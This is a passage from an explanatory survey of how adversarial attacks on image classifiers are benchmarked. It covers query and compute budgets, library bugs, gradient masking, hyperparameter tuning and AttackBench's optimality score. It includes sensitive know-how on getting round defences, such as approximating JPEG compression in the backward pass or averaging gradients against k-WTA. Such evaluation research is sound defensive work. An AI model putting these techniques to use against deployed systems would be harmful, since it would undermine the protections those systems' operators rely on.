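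Much of the difference probably comes from batching. A graphics processor handles images far more efficiently in batches than one at a time, but only AdvLib's code can batch them during the budget search. With batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, BIM took 692 seconds and PGD took 282. When Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks on one image at a time, BIM took 10.2 seconds and PGD took 10.0. The slower times in the table may therefore be due more to the code than to the attack methods.

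Running time also depends on the hardware, so times from different papers are not comparable. Pass counts are a better basis for a ranking that other researchers will extend, because they can be compared across papers. But someone choosing an attack to run also needs to know its running time and memory use.

Pass counts also leave out the work an attack does outside the model. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a review of 164 attacks that do not use the target model's internals, compared two attacks that see only labels. BayesOpt chooses each query by fitting a statistical model to the earlier ones, which becomes slow and memory-intensive as queries accumulate. RayS uses a search that needs much less computation. On an ImageNet classifier, BayesOpt had the higher success rate for the same number of queries, up to its limit of 1,000, but RayS had the higher success rate for the same running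 time. BayesOpt would suit an attacker who pays for each query or risks detection, while RayS would suit one who can query freely but has a slow computer.

### Gradients, scores and labels

Matching query counts is meaningful only if each query returns the same kind of information. The amounts differ enormously:

| What the attack receives | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | one of 10 classes | one of 1,000 classes |
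| All scores | 10 numbers | 1,000 numbers |
| Gradient of one loss | 3,072 numbers | 150,528 numbers |

An attack with access only to scores can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value slightly, checking how the scores change, and repeating this for every value. On CIFAR-10, that takes 3,073 queries, including one for the unaltered image, to approximate the gradient that a single forward and backward pass would compute. Practical score-based attacks need far fewer queries because they test random directions or don't use a gradient. Therefore, no fixed number of score queries is equivalent to one backward pass.

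An attack that sees only the predicted label gets even less information. If it is targeted, each query shows only whether the model predicts the target class. Suya and colleagues put the success rate of the best label-only attack at 20% with 10,000 queries, while attacks that see all the scores succeed almost every time with the same number of queries.

An attack that needs only labels can also run when scores are available, so it belongs among the baselines for attacks that use scores. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a setting where the model returns only its top class and that class's score. Their version clearly beat the previous best attack for this setting, but it mostly lost to SignFlip, which ignores the score. Without SignFlip in the comparison, the adapted attack would have looked like the best available.

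The usual measures of query efficiency also suit some attacks better than others. As *BlackboxBench* explains, score-based attacks usually start from the original image and search for an error within a fixed perturbation budget. They can stop at the first success, so the average number of queries suits them well. Most decision-based attacks, like the Boundary Attack, start from an image that already fools the classifier and use their queries to shrink the perturbation. For both types, a tester can record how many queries it takes to bring the perturbation within the budget, and count an image as a failure if that never happens.

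### Attacks that also use substitute models

Some attacks query the target model and also use substitute models that the attacker can inspect. The query count does not reflect this advantage. One such attack, ODS-RGF, uses the gradients of substitute models to choose the directions it tests. In its original paper, ODS-RGF needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which used no substitute models.

Suya and colleagues repeated the comparison and gave Square Attack the same four substitutes. Their method, Hybrid-Square, first builds adversarial examples on the substitutes and tries them on the target. It runs Square Attack only on the images where this fails.

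| Attack | Uses substitutes | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | yes | 100% | 117 |

With equal access, the older attack needs less than a tenth as many queries as the attack that had replaced it. Much of the saving presumably comes from images on which the substitute's adversarial example worked immediately. *BlackboxBench* also found that score-based attacks with substitutes generally need fewer queries and smaller perturbations than those without. A table that includes both groups should therefore mark which attacks had substitutes.

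### Budgets for transfer attacks

On a plot of success against queries, a pure transfer attack would appear to need almost no computation, because all its computation takes place on the substitute models. The amount depends on the number of substitutes and on how long the attack runs on them.

*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) measured the effect of the number of substitutes, using a momentum-based attack. The success rates are averages over eight target models:

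| Substitutes used | Success rate | Minutes | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four in every iteration | 45.2% | 5.4 | 18.4 GB |
| The same three in every iteration | 40.6% | 4.5 | 13.3 GB |
| Three of the four, selected anew in each iteration | 45.2% | 4.6 | 13.3 GB |

Dropping one substitute model lowered the success rate by 4.6 points. Selecting three models from the full set in each iteration avoided this loss and used no more memory. Papers should therefore report the number of models available to an attack and the number it runs in each iteration as separate budgets.

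Untargeted transfer attacks usually run for 10 iterations. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) traces this number to MI-FGSM, an early attack with momentum whose setting later papers copied. Among the seven attacks it tested, VMI-FGSM kept improving with more iterations, while the best number for the others varied. Running every attack for 10 iterations will therefore suit some better than others.

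Suya and colleagues showed that giving attacks equal time instead of equal iterations can reverse their ranking. They ran targeted transfer attacks on 100 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and four substitute models. After 100 iterations, SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM is nearly twice as fast, and it was ahead when each attack had 30 minutes per batch of five images. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% at 40 iterations, the usual number for targeted attacks, to nearly 80% in a longer run. That run still took less time than 40 iterations of Admix-FGSM, another attack in the comparison.

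Running a transfer attack for more iterations does not always raise its success rate. Against one adversarially trained model, an attack's success rate peaked after about 10 iterations, although its loss on the substitute models kept improving. Success on the substitutes doesn't show when to stop either, because it reached 100% almost immediately, long before the attacks stopped improving on the target. A tester who uses the target's predictions to pick each attack's best iteration gives the attack information that a real transfer attack would not have. It is safer to choose the number of iterations on a separate model and then keep it fixed.

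The attacks should also be allowed the same additions. Some methods average many gradients in each iteration, which takes more computation. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) calls it unfair to compare them directly with methods that use less computation, which could also average gradients and apply random changes to the input. In that study, replacing the basic optimiser with a stronger one improved almost every method for computing gradients, but most of these methods then had a less obvious advantage over the baseline with the same optimiser. Standard additions to an old method may therefore provide part of the gain published for a new one.

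The perturbation budget can also bias the comparison. According to *BlackboxBench*, transfer attacks that aim for semantically meaningful changes generally need larger budgets to stay effective, so testing only at 16/255 may make them look stronger than they would at smaller budgets.

### A decision-based comparison on CIFAR-10

Zhou and colleagues matched access in their 2026 tests of RLGPA by comparing its query count only with those of SparseEvo and Pointwise, two other sparse attacks that use only the predicted label. They left out score-based attacks because scores provide more information than labels, and they did not rank the white-box attacks by query count either.

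All three attacks start from an image that already causes the desired error. They restore pixel values to their originals, using label queries to check whether the error remains. SparseEvo evolves a set of masks that mark which values stay changed. RLGPA divides the changed values into groups and restores one group per query, undoing the restoration if the image leaves the target class. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image differ at the start, RLGPA's coarsest setting puts about 13 values in each group. Trying every group once takes 237 queries, so a budget of 1,000 allows only about four rounds.

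The table shows targeted results on 100 CIFAR-10 images. An attack counts as successful only if the share of values it changes is within the sparsity limit. A limit of 0.05 allows 153 changed values, and 0.01 allows 30.

| Attack | Limit 0.05, 1,000 queries | Limit 0.05, 2,000 queries | Limit 0.01, 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseEvo | 90% | 95% | 25% |
| RLGPA | 24% | 99% | 61% |
| Pointwise | 0% | 11% | 0% |

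SparseEvo leads RLGPA by 66 points at 1,000 queries, but RLGPA leads by 4 points at 2,000. With the same 2,000 queries, the stricter limit widens RLGPA's lead to 36 points.

The median number of changed values explains both effects. SparseEvo makes most of its progress early, and its median falls only from about 65 to 56 between 1,000 and 2,000 queries. Over the same range, RLGPA's median falls from about 267 to 26, dropping below SparseEvo's. At the full budget, both medians are well below the looser limit of 153, so that limit barely separates the attacks. A limit of 30 separates them clearly because it falls between the two medians.

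Which attack in the table is better depends on the query limit and how many changed values are acceptable. SparseEvo is the better choice for someone limited to 1,000 queries who can accept 153 changed values, while RLGPA is better for someone with 2,000 queries who needs very few changes. Plotting the median sparsity against the number of queries, as Zhou and colleagues also do, shows where one attack overtakes the other.

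The sparsity limit can even reverse the order without any change in the query budget. This happened in untargeted attacks on an ImageNet vision transformer, where limits of 0.001 and 0.005 allow about 150 and 750 changed values:

| Attack | 2,000 queries, limit 0.001 | 2,000 queries, limit 0.005 | 5,000 queries, limit 0.001 | 5,000 queries, limit 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseEvo | 27.0% | 74.0% | 30.0% | 93.0% |
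| RLGPA | 32.5% | 51.5% | 63.0% | 98.0% |

With 2,000 queries, RLGPA leads by 5.5 points at the strict limit but trails by 22.5 points at the looser one. With 5,000 queries, it leads at both limits.

### Whether earlier images count as cost

The 2,000-query limit applies to each image, but RLGPA carries what it learns from one image to the next. It trains a small neural network that chooses how to group the changed values and in what order to restore them. By the end of the test, the network has used information from up to 200,000 label queries.

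Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters on 100 CIFAR-10 images, again with targeted attacks, 2,000 queries per image and a sparsity limit of 0.01:

| Version of RLGPA | Success rate | Median changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning across the test images | 59% | 24.5 |
| Learns on 120 other images, then stays fixed | 58% | 26 |
| Always uses one fixed rule | 57% | 25.5 |
| Starts learning afresh on every image | 21% | 122.5 |

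Without what it learned on other images, the network scores only 21%, no better than SparseEvo's 25% in the main comparison. An attacker with only one image to alter would therefore gain little from the learning version, whose results on a test set may also depend on the order of the images.

The extra queries are easier to count when an attack learns in advance. At 2,000 queries each, the 120 practice images need up to 240,000 queries. This adds up to 2,400 queries per image if the attack is tested on 100 images, but only 24 if it is tested on 10,000. With 100 test images, the total can therefore reach 4,400 queries per image, more than twice the stated budget. Fewer practice images might be enough, since in a separate test on 20 images the success rate rose from 20% to 60% after practice on 40 images and changed little after that.

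The fixed rule avoids the problem because it uses no information from other images. It orders the groups by how often restoring their values has worked earlier on the same image. Its success rate did not differ significantly from the learning version's. RLGPA's large lead over SparseEvo therefore seems to come mainly from how it restores values, and most of that lead would probably remain under a strict limit for each image. The 57% may slightly overstate how well the fixed rule works, because this was the strongest of the fixed rules on the images used to compare them.

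Other attacks need many more initial queries. An attacker can query the target model to train a copy of it, then use that copy for every later image. Suya and colleagues cite a method that needs at least 4 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 model. That is 400 queries per image over the full CIFAR-10 test set, but 40,000 per image in a test on 100 images. A paper that uses such a method should report the initial queries separately, so that readers can divide them by the number of images they expect to attack.

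## Checking that each attack runs as intended

An attack with the right access and enough computation can still do badly because its code contains an error or its settings don't suit the model. A comparison may then rank implementations and their settings more than the attack methods. Tests of different implementations of the same attack show how large this effect can be.

### The same attack in different libraries

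For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues gathered versions of 20 attacks from six public libraries and the original researchers' code. They had 102 programs, counting each norm separately, and ran them almost entirely with default settings. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code had an optimality score of 0.909, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) had 0.256.

Cinà and colleagues inspected the code and found that ART starts the attack from five random points at each budget, while the original starts from one. Five starts of 100 iterations each would use 1,000 passes on a single budget, which is half of AttackBench's limit. The attack could therefore run out of passes after two budgets, before trying any small ones. In a test at one budget with no limit on passes, the extra starts would help.

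The restarts may not be the only cause. ART's version also ran fewer backward passes per image than the original, 354 against 755, and Cinà and colleagues don't report rerunning it with one start.

These figures come from the 2024 AttackBench paper, which prints the scores as percentages. Its text gives ART's score as 26% and its table as 25.6%. In their 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues credit the 90.9% to the library AdvLib, but the 2024 results for individual models show that it belongs to the original code. Averages of those results also show that no library is best for every attack:

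| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Original code | AdvLib | Foolbox | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, ℓ1 | 0.91 | 0.81 | – | 0.26 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | – | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| FMN, ℓ2 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.54 | – |
| BIM, ℓ2 | – | – | 0.88 | 0.23 |

A tester who took both PGD and FMN from AdvLib would find FMN far ahead, 0.91 to 0.55, but with Foolbox, PGD would be ahead, 0.80 to 0.54. The tester could not detect this problem from the success rate, because the lower-scoring versions, AdvLib's PGD and Foolbox's FMN, both fooled the models on about 99% or more of images when perturbation size was unlimited.

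On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored 0.959 under ℓ2 and 0.970 under ℓ∞, while the original code scored 0.362 and 0.391. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used cross-entropy loss and that AdvLib uses DLR loss by default. They did not test whether this difference caused the gap, and it seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two implementations had similar ℓ2 scores on CIFAR-10 (0.93 for the original and 0.91 for AdvLib).

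Some programs crashed. Cinà and colleagues mention five programming errors but describe three:

- The original code for B&B, an attack that starts from misclassified images, crashes if any starting image in the batch is still classified correctly.
- DeepFool in the library TorchAttacks fails with an indexing error if a label equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN fails with a similar error when it projects the perturbation.

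An attack can also fail without crashing, which is harder to notice. In AttackBench's ℓ2 tests on CIFAR-10, the TorchAttacks version of APGD finished normally after one forward pass and no backward passes per image. Its reported success rate on the undefended model was 5.2%, presumably the images that the model already misclassified. When Cinà and colleagues ran ℓ∞ attacks on one image at a time, the same library's APGD performed about as well as the original. The fault is therefore probably in how the library's code handles batches, and it may occur only in combination with AttackBench's pass counter. The failed run still received an optimality score of 0.66 on the undefended model, although by definition an attack that finds nothing scores 0. Pass counts and success rates are therefore worth checking before trusting a score.

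### The DeepSec benchmark

Faulty versions of attacks had already undermined an earlier benchmark. DeepSec, which Ling and colleagues published in 2019, tested 16 attacks and 13 defences using newly written code. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, compared some of its success rates on MNIST with results from other code:

| Attack | DeepSec | Other result | Source of the other result |
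|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own version, on DeepSec's model |
| JSMA, a sparse attack | 76% | 95% | the CleverHans library |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% | earlier paper |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | earlier paper |

The first gap is too large to be chance. Carlini ran DeepSec's fast gradient sign code 16 times and got a mean of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations above the mean. The comparisons with earlier papers are less direct because the models may have differed.

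DeepSec's scoring also reversed the ranking of two attacks. Against one adversarially trained model, it reported a success rate of 39% for a single-step attack targeting the least likely class and 16.3% for the iterative version. But DeepSec calculated each rate only over images that had already fooled an undefended model, which were 134 of 1,000 for the single-step attack and all 1,000 for the iterative one. The single-step attack therefore fooled the defended model on about 52 images and the iterative attack on 163.

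Carlini examined the code for four attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each, although correct open-source versions already existed. Anyone who rewrites an attack should run the new and old code on the same model and images and compare the distances image by image, because an average might hide differences.

### Six failures and their fixes

Correct code can still fail on a particular model. One common reason is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe six failures, including two kinds of gradient masking, and give an automatic test for each:

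| Failure | Warning sign | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Bypass or approximate the part of the model that blocks it |
| Noisy gradient | At 100 random points within 0.001 of the image, the loss differs by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random changes |
| Discarded success | The final image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image |
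| Search stopped too early | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools a simplified model but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The first failure can come from a saturated loss. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network to be so confident that the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes. Using a loss defined directly on the logits restores the gradient. Other defences apply a step with no useful derivative to the image, such as JPEG compression. An attacker can compute this step exactly in the forward pass and treat it in the backward pass as if it left the image unchanged. This works because compression changes the image only slightly.

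Noisy gradients are the main problem with k-WTA, a defence that keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps. The loss at nearby points differed by 41% on average, compared with 0.06% for an ordinary adversarially trained model. Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 random changes to find a more useful direction for the attack.

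Such a model can also change the ranking of attacks. One of AttackBench's five CIFAR-10 models is k-WTA. On the other four, the original versions of APGD and FAB both have an average ℓ2 score of 0.93. On k-WTA, APGD still scores 0.93, but FAB scores 0.01, which lowers its overall average to 0.75. FAB uses gradients to estimate where the class boundary lies, so misleading gradients probably hurt it more than they hurt APGD.

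Gradient masking can also appear in defences that weren't designed to cause it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients with some batch sizes and learning rates.

The third failure was a fault in widely used code. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and TorchAttacks 3.2.6 returned the last image they tried, even if an earlier one had succeeded. In a test of k-WTA, this fault discarded successful attacks on 23% of images. A wrapper that stores the best image, like AttackBench's, fixes the problem without changing the attack.

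A search can stop too early if its steps are too small or too few. One defence, an ensemble of different networks, was originally tested with 10 PGD steps of size 0.003 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Even if every step went in the same direction, a pixel value could move only 0.030 from where it started. Steps can also be too large. With a step of 2ε or more, the sign version of PGD sends nearly every pixel value to one end of its permitted range, so it can't settle on values in between. APGD starts with steps of that size and then halves them.

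The fifth failure occurred in a test of the JPEG defence. The attack ran on a network without the compression step, and most of the resulting images did not fool the defended model. If a defence adds a "reject" class for suspicious images, the attack may push an image into that class and get stuck there. Pintor and colleagues prevented this by changing the loss so that the attack avoided that class.

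They repeated the original tests of seven defences, ran APGD with two losses, and then applied the fixes. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, measured on 100 images per defence. The distilled model is for MNIST, and the others are for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Original test | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-WTA | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
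| Random image transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble of networks | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector that checks nearby predictions | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Detector with a reject class | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

APGD's automatic step size was enough to break the ensemble, but neither loss was reliable against every defence. DLR was far better against distillation, and cross-entropy was far better against both detectors. On the detector with a reject class, the scores for different classes were often almost equal, which made DLR's denominator extremely small and the loss useless. A comparison of attacks on only one of these defences could therefore strongly favour either loss, depending on the defence chosen.

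### Checks before comparing attacks

Pintor and colleagues look for missing and noisy gradients on 10 images before the full run, because either problem would make the rest of the test pointless. Four further checks, all recommended by Carlini and colleagues, need only the attacks' own results:

1. Remove the limit on perturbation size. The success rate should reach 100%. In AttackBench, Foolbox's version of B&B reached only 38% under ℓ1, so something was clearly wrong. Passing this check is not enough, since ART's weak version of APGD reached 98.8%.
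2. Increase the budget gradually. Robust accuracy should never rise. In DeepSec's results on MNIST, an attacker was less likely to succeed with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. Testers who carry successes over from smaller budgets should do this check first, because carrying them over makes the curve fall even if the attack is faulty.
3. Double the number of steps. The success rate should hardly change. Carlini and colleagues say that gradient-based attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, although one published test needed a million.
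4. Run a gradient-free attack on the same images. It should do worse than the gradient-based attack, and there should be very few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. If there are many, gradient masking is likely.

The third check needs judgement when all attacks share a pass limit, because an attack that is working correctly may still be improving when it reaches the limit. Its result is valid for that limit, but a paper should not present it as the best the attack can do.

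The fourth check can miss masking if the gradient-free attack fails too. Carlini and colleagues warn that this often happens with models that behave randomly. RobustBench uses a version of this check that flags a model if Square Attack leaves lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that the check can miss flawed tests, because finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and takes more computation.

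A warning sign does not prove that a model's robustness is overestimated. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD with an unlimited budget on ten images for each of six published defences. The attack failed on two to five images for each of five models and on all ten for the sixth. They call all six evaluations unreliable. The failures show that the search got stuck, but Pintor and colleagues did not go on to find a lower robust accuracy for these models.

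### Default settings or tuned settings

An attack that works correctly can still rank poorly because of its settings. Default settings are easy to reproduce, and AttackBench uses them for nearly every attack. But Carlini and colleagues point out that developers chose and tested existing defaults on existing defences, so these settings may work poorly on new defences. Older attacks are at a particular disadvantage if the developers of a new attack tune it on the models used for the comparison.

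*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (Floris, Mura and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the settings of FMN can matter. An automatic search for the best settings tried two losses with several optimisers and rules for reducing the step size, on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Average robust accuracy at 8/255 was between 64% and 68% with the logit difference, but between 83% and 96% with cross-entropy, even after tuning. These results came from the small set of images used for tuning, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

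*HO-FMN*, the 2024 follow-up, added the DLR loss and changed how the attack rescales gradients and sets its starting radius. Cross-entropy then appeared in the three best combinations for two of the nine CIFAR-10 models, with median perturbations within 2% of the best. The poor results in 2023 therefore probably came from how cross-entropy worked with the rest of the program, not from the loss alone.

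The follow-up tested 12 combinations of loss, optimiser and step-size rule on each model. For each combination it ran 32 trials on batches of 128 images. The first eight trials used settings spread across the allowed range, and the other 24 used settings that a statistical model predicted would give the smallest median perturbation. The table compares default FMN and untuned APGD with the combination that did best in tuning, using 1,000 separate images per dataset. It gives average robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, where a lower value means a stronger attack.

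| Attack | CIFAR-10, nine models | ImageNet, three models |
|---|---|---|
| FMN, default | 68.1% | 61.7% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 67.2% | 60.2% |
| APGD, DLR | 65.8% | 61.1% |
| FMN, tuned | 65.5% | 59.5% |

FMN comes last on both datasets with its default settings and first after tuning. Some of that improvement may come from the changes to the attack itself. Its lead over APGD is small. On CIFAR-10, tuned FMN beat APGD with DLR on four models, lost on four and tied on one. The researchers count seven wins out of nine because they compare the best of three tuned combinations on the test images with the better of two versions of APGD.

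Tuning can also miss the best settings. For two of the CIFAR-10 models, the best step size found was the smallest one allowed, and for one ImageNet model it was the largest. A wider range might have given better results.

The computation used for tuning is easy to overlook. One run of FMN on a batch took 7.5 seconds, while tuning one combination took 263 seconds, so tuning all 12 would take about 53 minutes per model. With one forward and one backward pass per step, the 200-step trials add up to about 19.7 million passes. That is nearly 20,000 passes for each of the 1,000 test images, about twice AutoAttack's maximum. Spread over the full CIFAR-10 test set, the same total would be about 2,000 passes per image.

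A fair comparison can use default settings for every attack, or give every attack the same number of tuning trials on images outside the test set. Reporting both sets of results would show how much of a new attack's lead comes from tuning. APGD needs less tuning than most attacks because it adjusts its own step size, but the tester still has to choose the loss and the number of restarts.

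## Ranking attacks over the whole curve

Correctly run attacks give a tester a robustness curve for each attack on each model. To rank the attacks by these curves, the tester needs to reduce each curve to a number. AttackBench uses an optimality score, which compares the area under an attack's curve with the area under the empirical frontier. The frontier is the curve built from the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image.

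### From distances to a score

A stronger attack makes robust accuracy fall at smaller budgets, so it leaves less area under the curve. The area follows directly from the distances. If an attack fools the model on an image at distance d, that image adds 1/n to the height of the curve at every budget below d, where n is the number of images, and nothing from d onwards. Up to a limit ε₀, the image therefore adds an area of min(d, ε₀)/n, where min means the smaller of the two. Adding up all the images gives

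area = (min(d₁, ε₀) + min(d₂, ε₀) + … + min(dₙ, ε₀)) / n.

The area is thus the mean distance, except that failures and distances above ε₀ count as ε₀. An ordinary mean cannot include failures without an arbitrary penalty, and here ε₀ is the penalty. Cinà and colleagues set it to the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero robust accuracy, which is the frontier's distance for the hardest image. They then define the score on one model as

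score = (ρ₀ × ε₀ − area of the attack) / (ρ₀ × ε₀ − area of the frontier),

where ρ₀ is the model's accuracy without an attack. The product ρ₀ × ε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds. Such an attack scores 0, and an attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1. (The published formula prints robust accuracy at ε₀ instead of ρ₀, but the accompanying text describes ordinary accuracy. Robust accuracy at ε₀ is zero by definition, so the printed version would give scores of 1 or more. Scionis and colleagues write the formula with ordinary accuracy.)

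In the earlier example with ten images, attack A needed distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Attack B matched it on the first seven images and failed on the last three. If these are the only two attacks, A is the frontier and ε₀ is 2.0. A's area is 8.0/10 = 0.80. B's is (3.5 + 3 × 2.0)/10 = 0.95, because each failure counts as 2.0. The model classifies all ten images correctly, so B's score is

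(2.0 − 0.95) / (2.0 − 0.80) = 1.05/1.20 = 0.875.

Images that the model already gets wrong do not affect the score. They have distance 0 for every attack, so including them reduces ρ₀ and both areas in the same proportion. Adding two such images to the ten leaves B's score at 0.875, although the same change lowered A's median and mean distances in the earlier example.

### How one hard image can hide a doubling in size

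Suppose a third attack, C, succeeds on every image but always needs twice A's distance. Its distances on the last two images, 3.0 and 4.0, each count as 2.0. Its area is then 1.30 and its score is 0.70/1.20 = 0.58.

Suppose A needs a distance of 10 on the hardest image instead of 2, and C needs 20. If nothing else changes, ε₀ rises to 10. The areas become 1.60 for A and 2.20 for C, and C's score rises to 7.8/8.4 = 0.93. B's score falls to 0.79 because each of its three failures now counts as a distance of 10.

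| Hardest image, and limit of the area | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs 2, area up to 2 | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.58 |
| Needs 10, area up to 10 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Needs 10, area up to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

One image has reversed the order of B and C, and C looks close to optimal even though it still doubles the perturbation on every image. When ε₀ is large, an attack gets most of its score for succeeding at all, and the distance matters little. If the frontier's mean distance is only 2% of ε₀ and the model classifies every image correctly, an attack that doubles every distance scores at least (1 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.02) = 0.98. Differences of one or two hundredths between high scores can therefore correspond to large differences in perturbation size.

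Reporting the median distance beside the score would reveal the problem. In both versions of the example, the median is 0.65 for A and 1.30 for C. A tester could also compute the area only up to the largest budget of practical interest, as in the last row of the table. The hardest image then has no special influence, and B correctly scores 1.00 because it matches A up to a budget of 1. The tester should choose the limit before seeing the results, because the limit can determine the ranking.

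### Scores depend on the other attacks

The frontier is the best result the tested attacks achieved, and smaller perturbations may exist. A score of 1 therefore means only that no other tested attack did better on any image.

Adding a new attack to the pool can lower the frontier and change the scores of all the other attacks. Their order on a model can change only if ε₀ falls, because otherwise their scores on that model all shrink by the same factor. In the second row of the table, suppose a new attack finds a perturbation of size 2 on the hardest image and does no better than A on the rest. The limit ε₀ drops from 10 to 2, B's score rises from 0.79 to 0.875, and C's falls from 0.93 to 0.58, so B overtakes C.

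ε₀ also tends to rise with the number of images, because a larger test set is more likely to include an unusually hard one. Scores from benchmarks with different images or pools are therefore not comparable, even for the same attack and model.

AttackBench averages each attack's scores over several models, giving every model equal weight. The order can therefore also change when a new attack lowers the frontier much more on one model than on another.

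### The leaders in AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues published their rankings at the AAAI conference in 2025. They ran untargeted tests of the 102 implementations on nine models, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet validation images. The paper reports 815 experiments, but the runs it lists add up to 650, with 102 implementations on each of five CIFAR-10 models and 35 on each of four ImageNet models.

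The three highest-scoring attacks for each norm were as follows. As before, "targeted APGD" counts any error as a success.

| Norm and dataset | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, CIFAR-10 | σ-zero, 0.984 | FMN, 0.853 | VFGA, 0.802 |
| ℓ0, ImageNet | σ-zero, 0.998 | FMN, 0.875 | VFGA, 0.712 |
| ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | PDPGD, 0.932 | APGD, 0.909 | FMN, 0.904 |
| ℓ1, ImageNet | APGD, 0.980 | PDPGD, 0.973 | Targeted APGD, 0.948 |
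| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | DDN, 0.929 | APGD, 0.929 | Targeted APGD, 0.922 |
| ℓ2, ImageNet | DDN, 0.986 | Targeted APGD, 0.981 | BIM, 0.973 |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | Targeted APGD, 0.976 | APGD, 0.975 | BIM, 0.946 |
| ℓ∞, ImageNet | Targeted APGD, 0.992 | PDPGD, 0.982 | FMN, 0.982 |

σ-zero's lead under ℓ0 is large on both datasets. Most of the other leads are small, and the first two attacks on CIFAR-10 are tied under ℓ2 and only 0.001 apart under ℓ∞. No attack reached 1, so even the leaders missed smaller perturbations that other attacks found.

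The leading attacks score higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 under every norm, but this does not show that they come closer to the smallest possible perturbations on ImageNet. The ImageNet frontier comes from about a third as many implementations, because Cinà and colleagues left out some that had done poorly on CIFAR-10. The models and the number of images also differ.

Scores for attacks that often fail need more caution, because some do not fit the formula. Examples are TorchAttacks' faulty APGD, mentioned earlier, and Foolbox's B&B. Cinà and colleagues list a score of 0.27 for B&B on the undefended CIFAR-10 model under ℓ2, although its success rate was only 5.4%, about the share of images that the model already misclassifies. The first three attacks in each row of the table succeeded on nearly every image, except VFGA. Its success rate was 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and 63.6% on ImageNet, so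 its third place on ImageNet is the least certain result.

### What the leading attacks have in common

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the best attacks normalise the gradient or use it only to choose a direction, so the length of a step does not depend on the size of the gradient. This helps when the gradient becomes very small, as it can with cross-entropy loss.

Every attack that ranked first also changes its step size during the run, as described earlier for DDN and APGD. A few attacks with fixed step sizes still did well, including BIM, which ranked third in two of the eight rankings.

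More elaborate optimisers seem to matter less. Only some of the leading attacks use Adam or momentum.

These comparisons are between complete attacks, which differ in many ways. To measure how much a shrinking step size contributes, researchers would have to run the same attack with and without it, keeping everything else fixed.

### How much the ranking depends on five models

A score averaged over five CIFAR-10 models can depend heavily on one of them. AttackBench uses an undefended network, a certified defence, two adversarially trained models and k-WTA, the defence whose loss jumps after tiny changes to the image. The next table shows ℓ2 averages recalculated from the scores that Cinà and colleagues give for each model. The last column averages only the undefended model and the model adversarially trained with data augmentation. PDGD is a relative of PDPGD. ALMA is a minimum-norm attack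 that adjusts the weight on misclassification as it runs.

| Attack, ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 | All five models | Without k-WTA | Two models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| APGD | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Targeted APGD | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| PDGD | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| FMN | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ALMA | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| FAB | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

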